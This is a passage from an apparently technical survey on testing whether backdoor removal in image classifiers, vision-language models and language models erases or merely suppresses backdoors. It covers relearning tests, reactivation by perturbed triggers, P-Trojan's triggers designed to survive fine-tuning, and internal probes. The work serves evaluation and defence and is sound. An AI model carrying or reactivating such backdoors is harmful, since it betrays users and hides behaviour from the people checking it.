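The tester should therefore run the same search, with the same seeds, prompts, budget and stopping rule, on a clean control that has gone through the same removal. If $S_B(\theta)$ is the set of strings tried on a model with budget $B$, the useful result is the difference between the best string for the treated model $\theta_T$ and the best string for the control $\theta_C$:

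$$\Delta_B = \max_{s \in S_B(\theta_T)}\mathrm{ASR}(J,s,\theta_T) - \max_{s \in S_B(\theta_C)}\mathrm{ASR}(J,s,\theta_C)$$

The highest attack success rate for each model should be measured on new prompts. If the best strings succeed 40% of the time on the treated model and 38% on the control, the search has found a weakness both models share. If the rates are 40% and 2%, the treated model probably retains part of its backdoor.

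The tester needs to run a separate search on the control rather than reuse a string found on the treated model. The search optimised that string for the treated model, so it may work less well on the control even if neither model has a backdoor.

Random choices during the search also affect the result, so one run per model is weak evidence. A tester could compare one run on the treated model with 19 on the control. If the models were equally vulnerable, the treated model's run would have the highest result only about one time in 20.

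### What a failed search shows

A failed search shows only that this method, with this budget, did not find a working string. To judge how strong that evidence is, the tester should first run the search on the backdoored model before removal, without using the known trigger as a seed. If the search can't find the backdoor there, its failure on the treated model is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

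If the search usually works, a failure does lower the probability that a backdoor remains. The Microsoft scanner missed five of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, or 12%. Suppose a tester considers it equally likely that a similar backdoor remains or that none does, and ignores false positives. After a failed scan, the probability that a backdoor remains is

$$\frac{0.12}{0.12 + 1} \approx 11\%$$

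This assumes that removal has not made the backdoor harder to find and that the scanner can find this kind of backdoor. If the scanner could not find half of the plausible backdoors, the chance of missing one would rise to $0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 = 56\%$, and the probability that a backdoor remains after a scan that finds nothing would be about 36%.

A search for a single string could miss many triggers. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several tokens appear in different parts of a prompt, as well as triggers based on topic, style or sentence structure. A trigger can also consist of pieces spread over a conversation, or be the act of fine-tuning the model, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes. Trying strings in a single prompt would not test for a fine-tuning trigger.

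Knowing what a backdoor makes the model do helps a tester find its trigger, but may not be enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues had this knowledge when they tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes inside the model that produced the backdoor behaviour, then compared those changes with human-interpretable features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

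*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This training changes the weights, so a tester should run it on a copy of the treated model, then test any trigger the copy outputs on both the original treated model and a clean control.

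## Relearning tests and the number of examples that bring a backdoor back

A relearning test changes the model's weights, unlike trigger variants and searches, which change only the input. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the treated model on a few backdoor examples, which pair the trigger with the payload, and measures how quickly the payload returns. A clean control model gets the same training. If the treated model regains the backdoor from far fewer examples than the control needs to learn it, the removal probably left part of the backdoor in place.

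### Why a suppressed backdoor returns quickly

Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) can relearn at very different speeds, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Let the log-odds of the payload on a triggered prompt be

$$z = ab - c$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the model recognises the trigger, $b$ is how strongly that recognition promotes the payload, and $c$ is everything that works against the payload. A suppressed model might have $a = b = 3$ and $c = 13$, while a clean control has $a = b = 0.1$ and $c = 4$. In both cases $z$ is about −4, so both models produce the payload about 1.8% of the time.

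If $p$ is the current probability of the payload and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one small training step on a backdoor example raises $z$ by about

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,(1-p)\,(a^2 + b^2 + 1)$$

The last bracket is 19 for the suppressed model and 1.02 for the control, so the same example has almost 19 times the effect on the suppressed model. This happens because each half of the old rule makes training the other half more effective. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same thing can happen whenever a removal method cancels a rule but leaves its parts in place.

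A relearning test can therefore help distinguish suppression from erasure, which a low ASR barely does. Suppose 80% of models with a suppressed backdoor would relearn it much faster than their controls, and 5% of models with an erased backdoor would do so by chance. If a model relearns much faster than its control, the odds that its backdoor was suppressed rather than erased are multiplied by 16. If it doesn't, those odds are divided by almost five, so passing the test is weaker evidence of erasure than failing it is of suppression. Nobody has measured these two percentages for language models.

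### The reactivation budget

The reactivation budget is the number of backdoor examples, at fixed training settings, that brings the ASR back to a stated level $\tau$:

$$N_\tau(\theta) = \min\{\, n : \mathrm{ASR}(J, t, \theta_n) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after fine-tuning on $n$ backdoor examples. The settings include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the clean examples in the mix. The comparison with the control is a ratio:

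$$r_\tau = \frac{N_\tau(\theta_T)}{N_\tau(\theta_C)}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the treated model $\theta_T$ relearns the backdoor no more easily than the control $\theta_C$. A ratio well below 1 suggests that part of the backdoor remains in $\theta_T$.

Plotting the ASR against the number of examples gives a reactivation curve. In this hypothetical case, the curve of the treated model climbs steeply from the start, while the control's stays flat for a while and then rises:

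| Backdoor examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 1% | 22% | 61% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Clean control | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 34% | 72% |

At a level of 50%, the budget is 10 examples for the treated model and 80 for the control, a ratio of one eighth. This is rough because the treated model crossed 50% somewhere between 5 and 10 examples and the control between 40 and 80, so the true ratio could be anywhere from one sixteenth to one quarter. The ratio also depends on the level chosen. At 10% the budgets are 5 and 20, a ratio of one quarter, and the control did not reach 90% within the range tested.

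A relearning test that uses only one number of examples can mislead in either direction. The two models look fairly similar with 80 examples, but with one or two, the attack success rate would probably stay near zero for both, and the treated model would seem to have passed.

### Retuning treated image classifiers

The most thorough relearning test of backdoor removal used image classifiers, not language models. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CROW, reported it in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. Their main model was ResNet-18, a moderate-sized network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They poisoned 5% of the 50,000 training pictures so that the model learned to give pictures with the trigger a label chosen by the attacker.

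The experiments used four kinds of backdoor. BadNet puts a small checkerboard in the corner of each poisoned picture, Blended mixes in faint noise, SSBA hides a different pattern in each picture, and LC poisons pictures without changing their labels. After the backdoor was removed, each model was "retuned" for five passes on 1,000 pictures. Between one and ten of these were poisoned, less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, and the rest were ordinary training pictures that kept the general accuracy up.

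The clean control went through the same retuning. The table gives the mean ASR before retuning, then the ASR after it for each backdoor with the number of backdoor examples used, all in per cent:

| Model | Before, mean | BadNet, 5 | Blended, 1 | SSBA, 10 | LC, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.7 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
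| ANP | 1.5 | 100.00 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| BAU | 2.9 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| SAM | 3.0 | 100.00 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 100.00 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances. BAU, SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean data, and BTI reconstructs the trigger from the model and trains against the reconstruction. Before retuning, the models treated with FST had the same mean ASR as the clean control. Retuning on a single Blended example then raised one model's ASR back to 99.87%. Across all their settings, Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, the two leading defences.

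The result is strong on average but does not hold for every method and backdoor. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the BadNet backdoor returned to only 17.94% after BAU. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data instead of 5%, a model treated with ANP reached 0.82% on the Blended backdoor, less than the clean control's 2.77%.

Min and colleagues tested only one number of examples for each backdoor, so they measured one point on the curve, not the reactivation budget. They argue that a clean model can't learn a backdoor from so little data, but they note in their appendix that using ten BadNet examples instead of five would significantly raise the clean model's ASR, which is one reason they kept the numbers small. At an ASR level of 50%, the treated ResNet-18 models had a BadNet budget of at most five examples, while the control's budget was above five by an unknown amount.

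Overwrite fine-tuning was the only existing method that consistently stayed close to the clean control. This is the best evidence so far that training on the true trigger can do more than suppress a backdoor. But the overwritten models had been trained on pictures with the trigger and correct labels, which is the opposite of the retuning, while the control had never been trained on the trigger at all. That extra training might make any model slower to learn the backdoor, whether or not it had one before. A fairer control would be a clean model that has also gone through overwrite fine-tuning.

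### Reactivating a backdoor through the input

Retuning requires control over the weights, which an attacker usually lacks once somebody else has deployed the model. Min and colleagues therefore looked for a change to the picture that has the same effect as the retuning. They trained a small network $\phi$ to generate a faint pattern for each picture $x$, so that the treated model would respond to the altered picture as the retuned model responds to the original:

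$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(f_{\text{retuned}}(x),\; f_{\text{treated}}(x + \epsilon\,\phi(x))\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\epsilon$ limits the change in each pixel to about 6% of its range.

The first version of the pattern also caused errors in the clean model. Image classifiers are generally vulnerable to small optimised disturbances, so the pattern probably exploited that weakness instead of the old backdoor. Min and colleagues added a penalty whenever the pattern made an overwritten model give a wrong answer, using that model as a substitute for a clean one. The final version raised the ASR on treated models by an average of 66.13 percentage points, while the ASR on clean models stayed low. The penalty partly explains this contrast, though the clean models were not used in the training.

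The method only needs to query the model during the attack, but preparing it requires a retuned copy of a model that has already undergone backdoor removal. When the copy had gone through a different removal method from the model under attack, the average ASR was 32.1%. A version for text would also need a different kind of search, because words can't be changed by a small percentage such as 6%.

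### Interpolating between the backdoored and treated weights

To explain why the backdoor returns so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of two models. If $W_0$ are the backdoored weights and $W_1$ the treated ones, each point on the straight line between them is a working set of weights:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

One test linearly interpolates between the weights of a model after backdoor removal and those of the original backdoored model, measuring the attack success rate (ASR) at points along the way. For most removal methods, ASR exceeded 20% before the backdoored weights made up half the mixture. After overwrite fine-tuning, ASR stayed at 2% or below up to the halfway point and rose only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

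Min and colleagues picture the training loss as having two valleys, one where the backdoor works and one where it doesn't. All the removal methods move the model into the second valley, but most leave it close to the ridge between the two, so a few steps of retuning bring the backdoor back. Overwrite fine-tuning moves the model much further from the ridge.

Interpolation needs no training, and a defender who received the backdoored model already has both sets of weights. However, it requires the known trigger, and it examines only one line through a space with millions of dimensions. Retuning need not follow that line. Even if the backdoor is far away along it, there could be an easy route back in another direction, so interpolation can support a relearning test but can't replace one.

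### Path-aware minimisation

If the explanation is right, pushing a model further along the line should make the backdoor harder to restore. Path-aware minimisation (PAM), the defence that Min and colleagues built on this idea, tests that prediction. It uses BTI's reconstructed triggers, so the defender doesn't need the true one. At each training step, PAM moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, calculates there how the weights should change, and applies that change to $W$:

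$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\Big(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert};\, x\Big),\, y\right)\right]$$

Ordinary fine-tuning slows down once the ASR at $W$ is low, because there is little left to correct. The backdoor is still active at the point nearer to $W_0$, so there is still something to correct there, and the model keeps changing.

On ResNet-18, the mean ASR after retuning was 4.55% with PAM, compared with 92.09% for BTI alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 categories, the mean with PAM was 7.48%. One backdoor there returned to 14.26%, while the clean control reached 2.72% on the same backdoor. PAM therefore comes close to the control but does not always match it.

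Varying $\rho$ shows how little the ordinary ASR reveals. For the Blended backdoor, the results in per cent were:

| Distance $\rho$ | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The usual ASR differs by only 0.4 points between $\rho = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, but after retuning the difference is more than 7 points. The table also supports the distance-based account, because larger steps gave more resistance, though they lowered accuracy by about two points.

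### Re-poisoning a vision-language model

The relearning test closest to one on a language model is in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A vision-language model answers questions about a picture using an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that connects the two. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter on 3,000 examples so that a visual trigger makes the model write "you have been hacked lol".

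OrthoPurify removes backdoors by editing the adapter's weights. It first fine-tunes the original adapter on 64 clean examples for eight steps to estimate how clean training would have changed it. It then finds directions in the suspect adapter's weight change that are nearly at right angles to that estimated change, and subtracts them. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and backdoor in the main experiment.

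For the relearning test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned treated versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples and plotted the ASR. They compared OrthoPurify with fine-pruning, which deletes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes, and with CLP, which deletes channels with unusually large weights. Models treated with fine-pruning or CLP returned to a high ASR after as few as 50 examples. The ASR of models treated with OrthoPurify rose substantially more slowly.

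The comparison with fine-pruning is more informative than the one with CLP. Fine-pruning had lowered the ASR to 0.59% for the BadNet trigger and 3.71% for TrojVLM, a backdoor that inserts the payload into an otherwise normal caption. On the ordinary test, its BadNet result looks almost as good as OrthoPurify's. CLP had left the ASR at 59.77% and 50.59% for the same two attacks, so it had never removed the backdoor.

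Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. That would be true if the purified model relearned the backdoor no faster than a model that never had it, but they do not report such a control. The original backdoors were trained with about 300 poisoned examples out of 3,000. Even a clean adapter might learn the backdoor from more than 300, so the curves beyond that point are weak evidence of what removal left behind. A clean control would have been especially useful at 50 examples, a sixth of the original number.

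In another experiment, an adapter containing only the directions OrthoPurify subtracts had a low attack success rate, which suggests that the backdoor also depended on directions that serve ordinary tasks. OrthoPurify keeps those directions, and they could make relearning easier.

### Relearning in machine unlearning

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on text-only language models after backdoor removal. The closest evidence comes from machine unlearning, where researchers train a model to forget particular knowledge, such as facts useful for building weapons, and then try to bring that knowledge back.

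Removed behavior often returns in relearning tests. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few samples of the forgotten text, or of related text, fully restored the knowledge, while samples from Wikipedia did not. Fine-tuning on biology also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. A biology text can't teach a model cybersecurity, so the fine-tuning must have undone something that was blocking both.

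A relearning test for backdoors could be more convincing if the tester planted two backdoors with different triggers and payloads, removed both, and then retrained the model on only the first. If the second came back too, the retraining examples could not have taught it, so removal must have left it in place.

Good results before relearning don't guarantee good results after it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before the attack let the most knowledge return on three of the models tested. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method does worse after one pass of training on the forgotten data. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, retraining a model on 20% of the forgotten pictures raised its accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

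The gain from relearning is hard to compare between two methods if one starts from a lower accuracy, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. Tests of backdoor removal should likewise compare methods that leave similar ASRs before relearning, rather than one that leaves 50% with one that leaves 1%. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also compares against a model retrained without the forgotten data, which corresponds to the clean control in a backdoor test. The paper's unlearning method resisted relearning better than three others but less well than the retrained model.

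The analogy with knowledge is limited because a backdoor is usually one simple rule, which a few examples state completely. Knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a few examples can't teach the ones they leave out. Recovering facts that weren't in the examples is therefore stronger evidence of suppression than recovering a backdoor, unless a clean control shows that the backdoor is hard to learn.

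### When the control also learns quickly

Large language models may need few examples to learn a new backdoor. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough to plant one during pretraining across model sizes. This may seem surprising, since larger models usually train on far more clean text.

A relearning test uses fine-tuning, so this result doesn't directly give the number of examples a control model needs to learn the backdoor. But it is a reason not to expect that number to grow with model size. If the control needs 80 examples, a treated model could need far fewer. If the control needs four, the treated model still needs at least one, so the ratio can't fall below one quarter, and the random choice of examples could hide any difference. Finding no gap would then be almost no evidence that the backdoor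 was erased.

The tester can make the gap easier to see by slowing learning in both models with a lower learning rate, fewer passes over the data or more clean examples in the training mix. The settings must be the same for both models. Repeating the test with different random selections of examples shows how much of the gap is due to chance.

Another possibility is that the treated model learns quickly for reasons that have nothing to do with the old backdoor. Removal may have made its weights easier to change, or the treated model may simply be better than the control at learning new rules. Teaching copies of both models some new combinations of trigger and payload would separate these explanations:

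| Trigger | Payload | What faster learning than the control suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Some part of the backdoor remains, or the model learns quickly in general |
| New | Old | The part that produces the payload remains |
| Old | New | The part that recognises the trigger remains |
| New | New | The model learns quickly in general |

Suppose the treated model learns to insult the user after "Current year 2023" from 10 examples, while the control needs 80. If the two models show the same gap when learning to write a French sentence after a new made-up word, the original gap is no evidence of a remaining backdoor. If both need 80 examples to learn the French rule, general learning speed can't explain the original gap.

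Damage from unlearning can also distort the results of a relearning test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a Zephyr-7B model that unlearning had severely damaged. Relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten topic by 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. The training had partly repaired the model rather than specifically restoring the forgotten knowledge. Three severely damaged Llama-3.1-8B models stayed damaged and regained almost nothing, which a tester might have mistaken for successful unlearning. Testers could catch both errors by measuring general ability before and after relearning.

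An attacker who can retrain the model and knows the trigger could plant a new backdoor anyway, which is a reason not to treat the reactivation budget as a direct measure of risk. The test mainly shows what removal left in the weights. The budget still matters for accidents, because a later user might train on a public dataset that contains a few of the original poisoned examples.

### Later fine-tuning on ordinary data

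Most later fine-tuning contains no triggers, but it can still weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, followed backdoors through two rounds of such training. They used three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the backdoor made the models refuse when the trigger appeared. The first round used clean film reviews from SST-2, the dataset the attacker had poisoned. The second taught the models programming and mathematics, with some clean reviews mixed in.

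Their own attack, P-Trojan, chooses the trigger $t$ so that training on the clean task also tends to strengthen the backdoor. It maximises the cosine similarity between the gradient of the backdoor loss, $G_b$, and the gradient of the clean loss, $G_c$:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \frac{G_b(t)^{\top} G_c}{\lVert G_b(t)\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert}$$

A gradient shows how a loss changes when the model changes. If the gradients of two losses point the same way, a step that reduces one loss usually reduces the other. On the smallest model, a plain trigger of rare tokens had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70% after the first round. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

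The table shows the ASR in per cent at release, after the reviews, and after programming and mathematics. The first row is a trigger optimised only to produce the payload at release, and the second is a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for release | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 4, 17 | 100, 77, 29 |
| Weight edit | 69, 48, 51 | 53, 54, 52 | 49, 53, 55 |
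| P-Trojan | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

In the first row, cleaning lowered the ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4%, and further training with no triggered examples then raised it to 17%. The paper doesn't discuss this increase. All its ASR figures are whole percentages, which would fit 100 test prompts. With that many prompts, the increase would be about three standard errors. It could still have a cause other than the backdoor, such as the second round of training making the model refuse more often in general, and measuring the payload rate without the trigger would help to check this. But the increase is a reason to measure the ASR again after ordinary fine-tuning.

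Users who try to preserve a model's old skills may also preserve its backdoor. When Cui and colleagues included clean reviews in the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan's ASR was 100% and accuracy on reviews was 87.79%. When they left the reviews out, ASR fell to 67% and accuracy to 80.83%. They cleaned the model only with ordinary data, so the study does not show whether P-Trojan would also survive overwrite fine-tuning.

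In other studies, the effect of clean data depends on the backdoor. The retriever in *Backdoor in the Loop* kept a large gap between triggered and untriggered questions after 5 to 30 passes of fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, whether or not 30% of its weights were pruned first. In *You Are the Trigger*, clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor that makes a speech model respond to one person's voice. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broader study of later fine-tuning, found that backdoors can be erased, partly survive or persist fully.

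Fine-tuning can even supply the data that a backdoor leaks. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), a secret instruction makes a model reveal the private data that a later user trained it on. As that user's training increased from one pass to ten, the text the attacker extracted matched the private data more closely. An ASR measured before release would not capture this harm, because the model had not yet been trained on the private data.

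Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. Such a backdoor can stay inactive on every prompt until a user trains the model on harmless data. Testers therefore have to fine-tune copies of both the treated model and a clean control on several ordinary datasets and look for new unwanted behaviour.

If the payload returns in a relearning test with 10 backdoor examples and 990 clean ones, the clean examples alone may have been enough to restore it. The first point on the reactivation curve should therefore be a copy of the treated model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and no backdoor examples, rather than the treated model without further training.

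## Checks inside the model

A relearning test shows only indirectly what removal left in the weights, while an internal check measures the weights or activations directly. In the earlier log-odds calculation, the suppressed model and the clean control produced the payload equally often, although the suppressed model recognised the trigger 30 times as strongly. Measuring how strongly each model recognises the trigger would distinguish them, but testing with the exact trigger would not, however many times it was repeated.

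An activation means little by itself, so every internal check is a comparison. The tester can compare the treated model with the backdoored model it came from, with a clean control, or with itself on prompts without the trigger. For example, weight interpolation requires the backdoored model, and the Cross Activation Shift Distance requires a completed removal of the same backdoor.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

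*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), a score for how much of a backdoor remains after removal. Its experiments used image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, so the results don't show how the score behaves on models that write text. The BEC compares the backdoored model $A$, the treated model $D$ and a clean model $C$ on the same triggered pictures.

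Zhu and colleagues first pick the backdoor-related neurons at each layer, which are the neurons in the backdoored model whose activations respond most to the trigger. They then take the neurons in the same positions in the other two models.

The second step compares these activations between models by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each pair of pictures, the tester calculates how similar one model's activations are and enters the result in a table $K$. The other model gives a table $L$. After centring both tables, so that their rows and columns average zero, the similarity is

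$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two models group the pictures in the same way, and close to 0 if the groupings are unrelated.

The last step rescales the similarity so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then averages over the $N$ layers:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(\ell)}_{D,A} - S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}{S^{(\ell)}_{A,A} - S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}$$

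Here $S^{(\ell)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the treated and backdoored models at layer $\ell$. The similarity of the backdoored model to itself is always 1. If the treated model has a similarity of 0.9 at some layer and the clean model has 0.4, that layer contributes

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 0.83$$

Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed well above zero in treated models, even where the attack success rate (ASR) was almost zero. It was notably high for models treated with FST, in which backdoors also returned quickly in the retuning experiments. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mostly disrupts the backdoor by resetting the model's last layers. The coefficient was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, three methods whose training resembles adversarial training.

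The score depends heavily on the clean model. With a clean similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.4, the same treated model would score $0.05/0.15 = 0.33$. The score may also be high for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. A treated model inherits the backdoored model's weights, so its neurons keep their positions. If the clean model started from different random weights, its neuron 12 doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the backdoored model, and the similarity will be low even for ordinary features. A tester could check this by calculating the same score for neurons that don't respond to the trigger. If they also score 0.83, the score mostly reflects inherited weights.

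CKA in its usual linear form also ignores the overall scale of activations. If a removal method shrank every backdoor activation to a hundredth of its former value, the similarity would not change. A high BEC could therefore reflect traces of the backdoor that are too weak to affect the output, and the tester needs a behavioural test to find out.

### Reactivation with slightly perturbed triggers

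If most of the backdoor is still there, a trigger close to the original might activate it. Zhu and colleagues searched for a single small change $\Delta$ to the trigger $\xi$ that would work on many pictures at once:

$$\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.05}\;\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f_D(x_{\xi+\Delta}),\, y'\big)$$

Here $y'$ is the attacker's label, and the limit of 0.05 means no pixel changes by more than 5% of its range. A second term in the objective, omitted here, also pushes down the strongest competing label. In the white-box version, the attacker can use the model's weights to find $\Delta$. In the black-box version, the attacker can only submit pictures and read the scores, up to 10,000 times per picture.

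The main experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with seven kinds of backdoor and 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the mean ASR over the seven backdoors, which was 98.26% before removal.

| Defence | Original trigger | Perturbed, white-box | Perturbed, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| i-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
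| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Clean model | not reported | 85.00 | 56.98 |

On average, the perturbation raised the ASR of treated models by 76.94 percentage points with access to the weights (white-box) and by 42.95 points without it (black-box). NC left four of the seven backdoors exactly as strong as before. On the three it weakened, the perturbation raised the mean ASR from 1.82% to 94.69% in the white-box test and to 42.60% in the black-box test.

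In the last row of the table, the same kind of search made a clean classifier, which has no backdoor to reactivate, give the attacker's label to 85.00% of pictures. These increases alone therefore don't show that a backdoor survived. Min and colleagues had encountered the same problem, and penalised patterns that also fooled an overwritten model. After i-BAU, the white-box ASR was no higher than the clean model's. In the black-box test, the models treated with NAD, SAU and FST all scored below the clean model.

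The difference is clearer in other settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, the white-box search succeeded on 39.76% of pictures with a clean model and 71.04% with treated ones. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the means were 61.72% and 79.31%, a gap of about 18 points, which is much smaller than the headline increase of 77. When the permitted change was large enough, the search succeeded almost every time on every treated model, so a tester should choose a limit at which the clean control still resists.

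The reactivation result supports the BEC. If the similar activations are more than inert leftovers, models with a higher BEC should be easier to reactivate, and Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between BEC and white-box ASR for most kinds of backdoor. However, each correlation is based on only six defences, and FT-SAM fits poorly. Its BEC was relatively low, but its white-box ASR was almost as high as FST's and its black-box ASR was the highest of all.

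An attacker can also prepare the perturbation on their own treated copies, without querying the target. This gave a mean ASR of 70.33% against FST. The published FT-SAM results for this test are identical to the white-box i-BAU results on all seven backdoors, so they are probably a copying error.

On CLIP, the attacker had poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs so that the model would classify triggered images as bananas. Ordinary fine-tuning left a mean ASR of 56.84%, and CleanCLIP, a defence designed for such models, left 26.84%. White-box perturbation raised these to 92.08% and 80.46%. The backdoors were already evident before perturbation, so these results are weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than those for SAU and FST. The comparison with clean models covers only the classifiers, not CLIP.

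### Features that detect the trigger and features that carry its effect

In language models, researchers can change the activations directly and see whether the behaviour changes. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues did this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) with Gaperon's two language backdoors. One sequence of three Latin-looking words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

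They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and its strength $h_j$ is zero for most inputs. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward blocks, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

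Antoun and colleagues first looked for features that detect the trigger. A good detector is active on the last token of the trigger in 5,000 triggered prompts, but inactive in 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any request for French or German. They scored each feature by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

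They then tested whether the features control the behaviour. In an ablation, they zeroed up to ten of the best detectors and let the model continue triggered prompts. In a steering test, they added a feature's direction to prompts without the trigger. Each row below shows the results for one autoencoder at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with 100 prompts per test. Rates are the share of continuations in the target language.

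| Trigger and place | Best F1 | Before ablation | After ablation | Steering, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French, feed-forward | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German, feed-forward | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

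Each of the six autoencoders contained a nearly perfect detector. Ablating the detectors in the attention and feed-forward outputs made almost no difference, but ablating those in the residual stream stopped the language switch. The model then wrote English in 89% of cases for the French trigger and 97% for the German one. In another run on the French trigger, ablation lowered the share of French continuations from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of continuations were in English. About a quarter were in neither language, which suggests that ablation damaged the model as well as suppressing the switch.

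An autoencoder can also suppress a backdoor by reproducing the activations badly. In four of the eight residual-stream runs at this layer, passing the activations through the autoencoder without ablating any features lowered the target-language rate to between 0% and 33%. Antoun and colleagues excluded these runs. A tester who skipped this check might have attributed the autoencoder's effect to the ablation.

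The successful runs also call for caution because their target was an average of one active feature per token. If they came close to that target, setting the trigger's feature to zero would delete nearly everything the autoencoder had kept about the last trigger token. The ablation would then be more like hiding the trigger from the later layers than removing one small component of the backdoor. Ablating the active feature on a neutral token in the same position would show how much of the effect is specific to the trigger.

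At the last layer, the best French features were active on most triggered prompts but also on much other text, and they mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based calculation ranked them among the features that contributed most to the French output. Yet ablating them raised the French rate from 71% to 77%, and steering with them produced French in at most 3% of cases. Earlier layers have probably already determined that the output will be French, and these features only reflect that.

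### Why a trace of the trigger is not proof of a working backdoor

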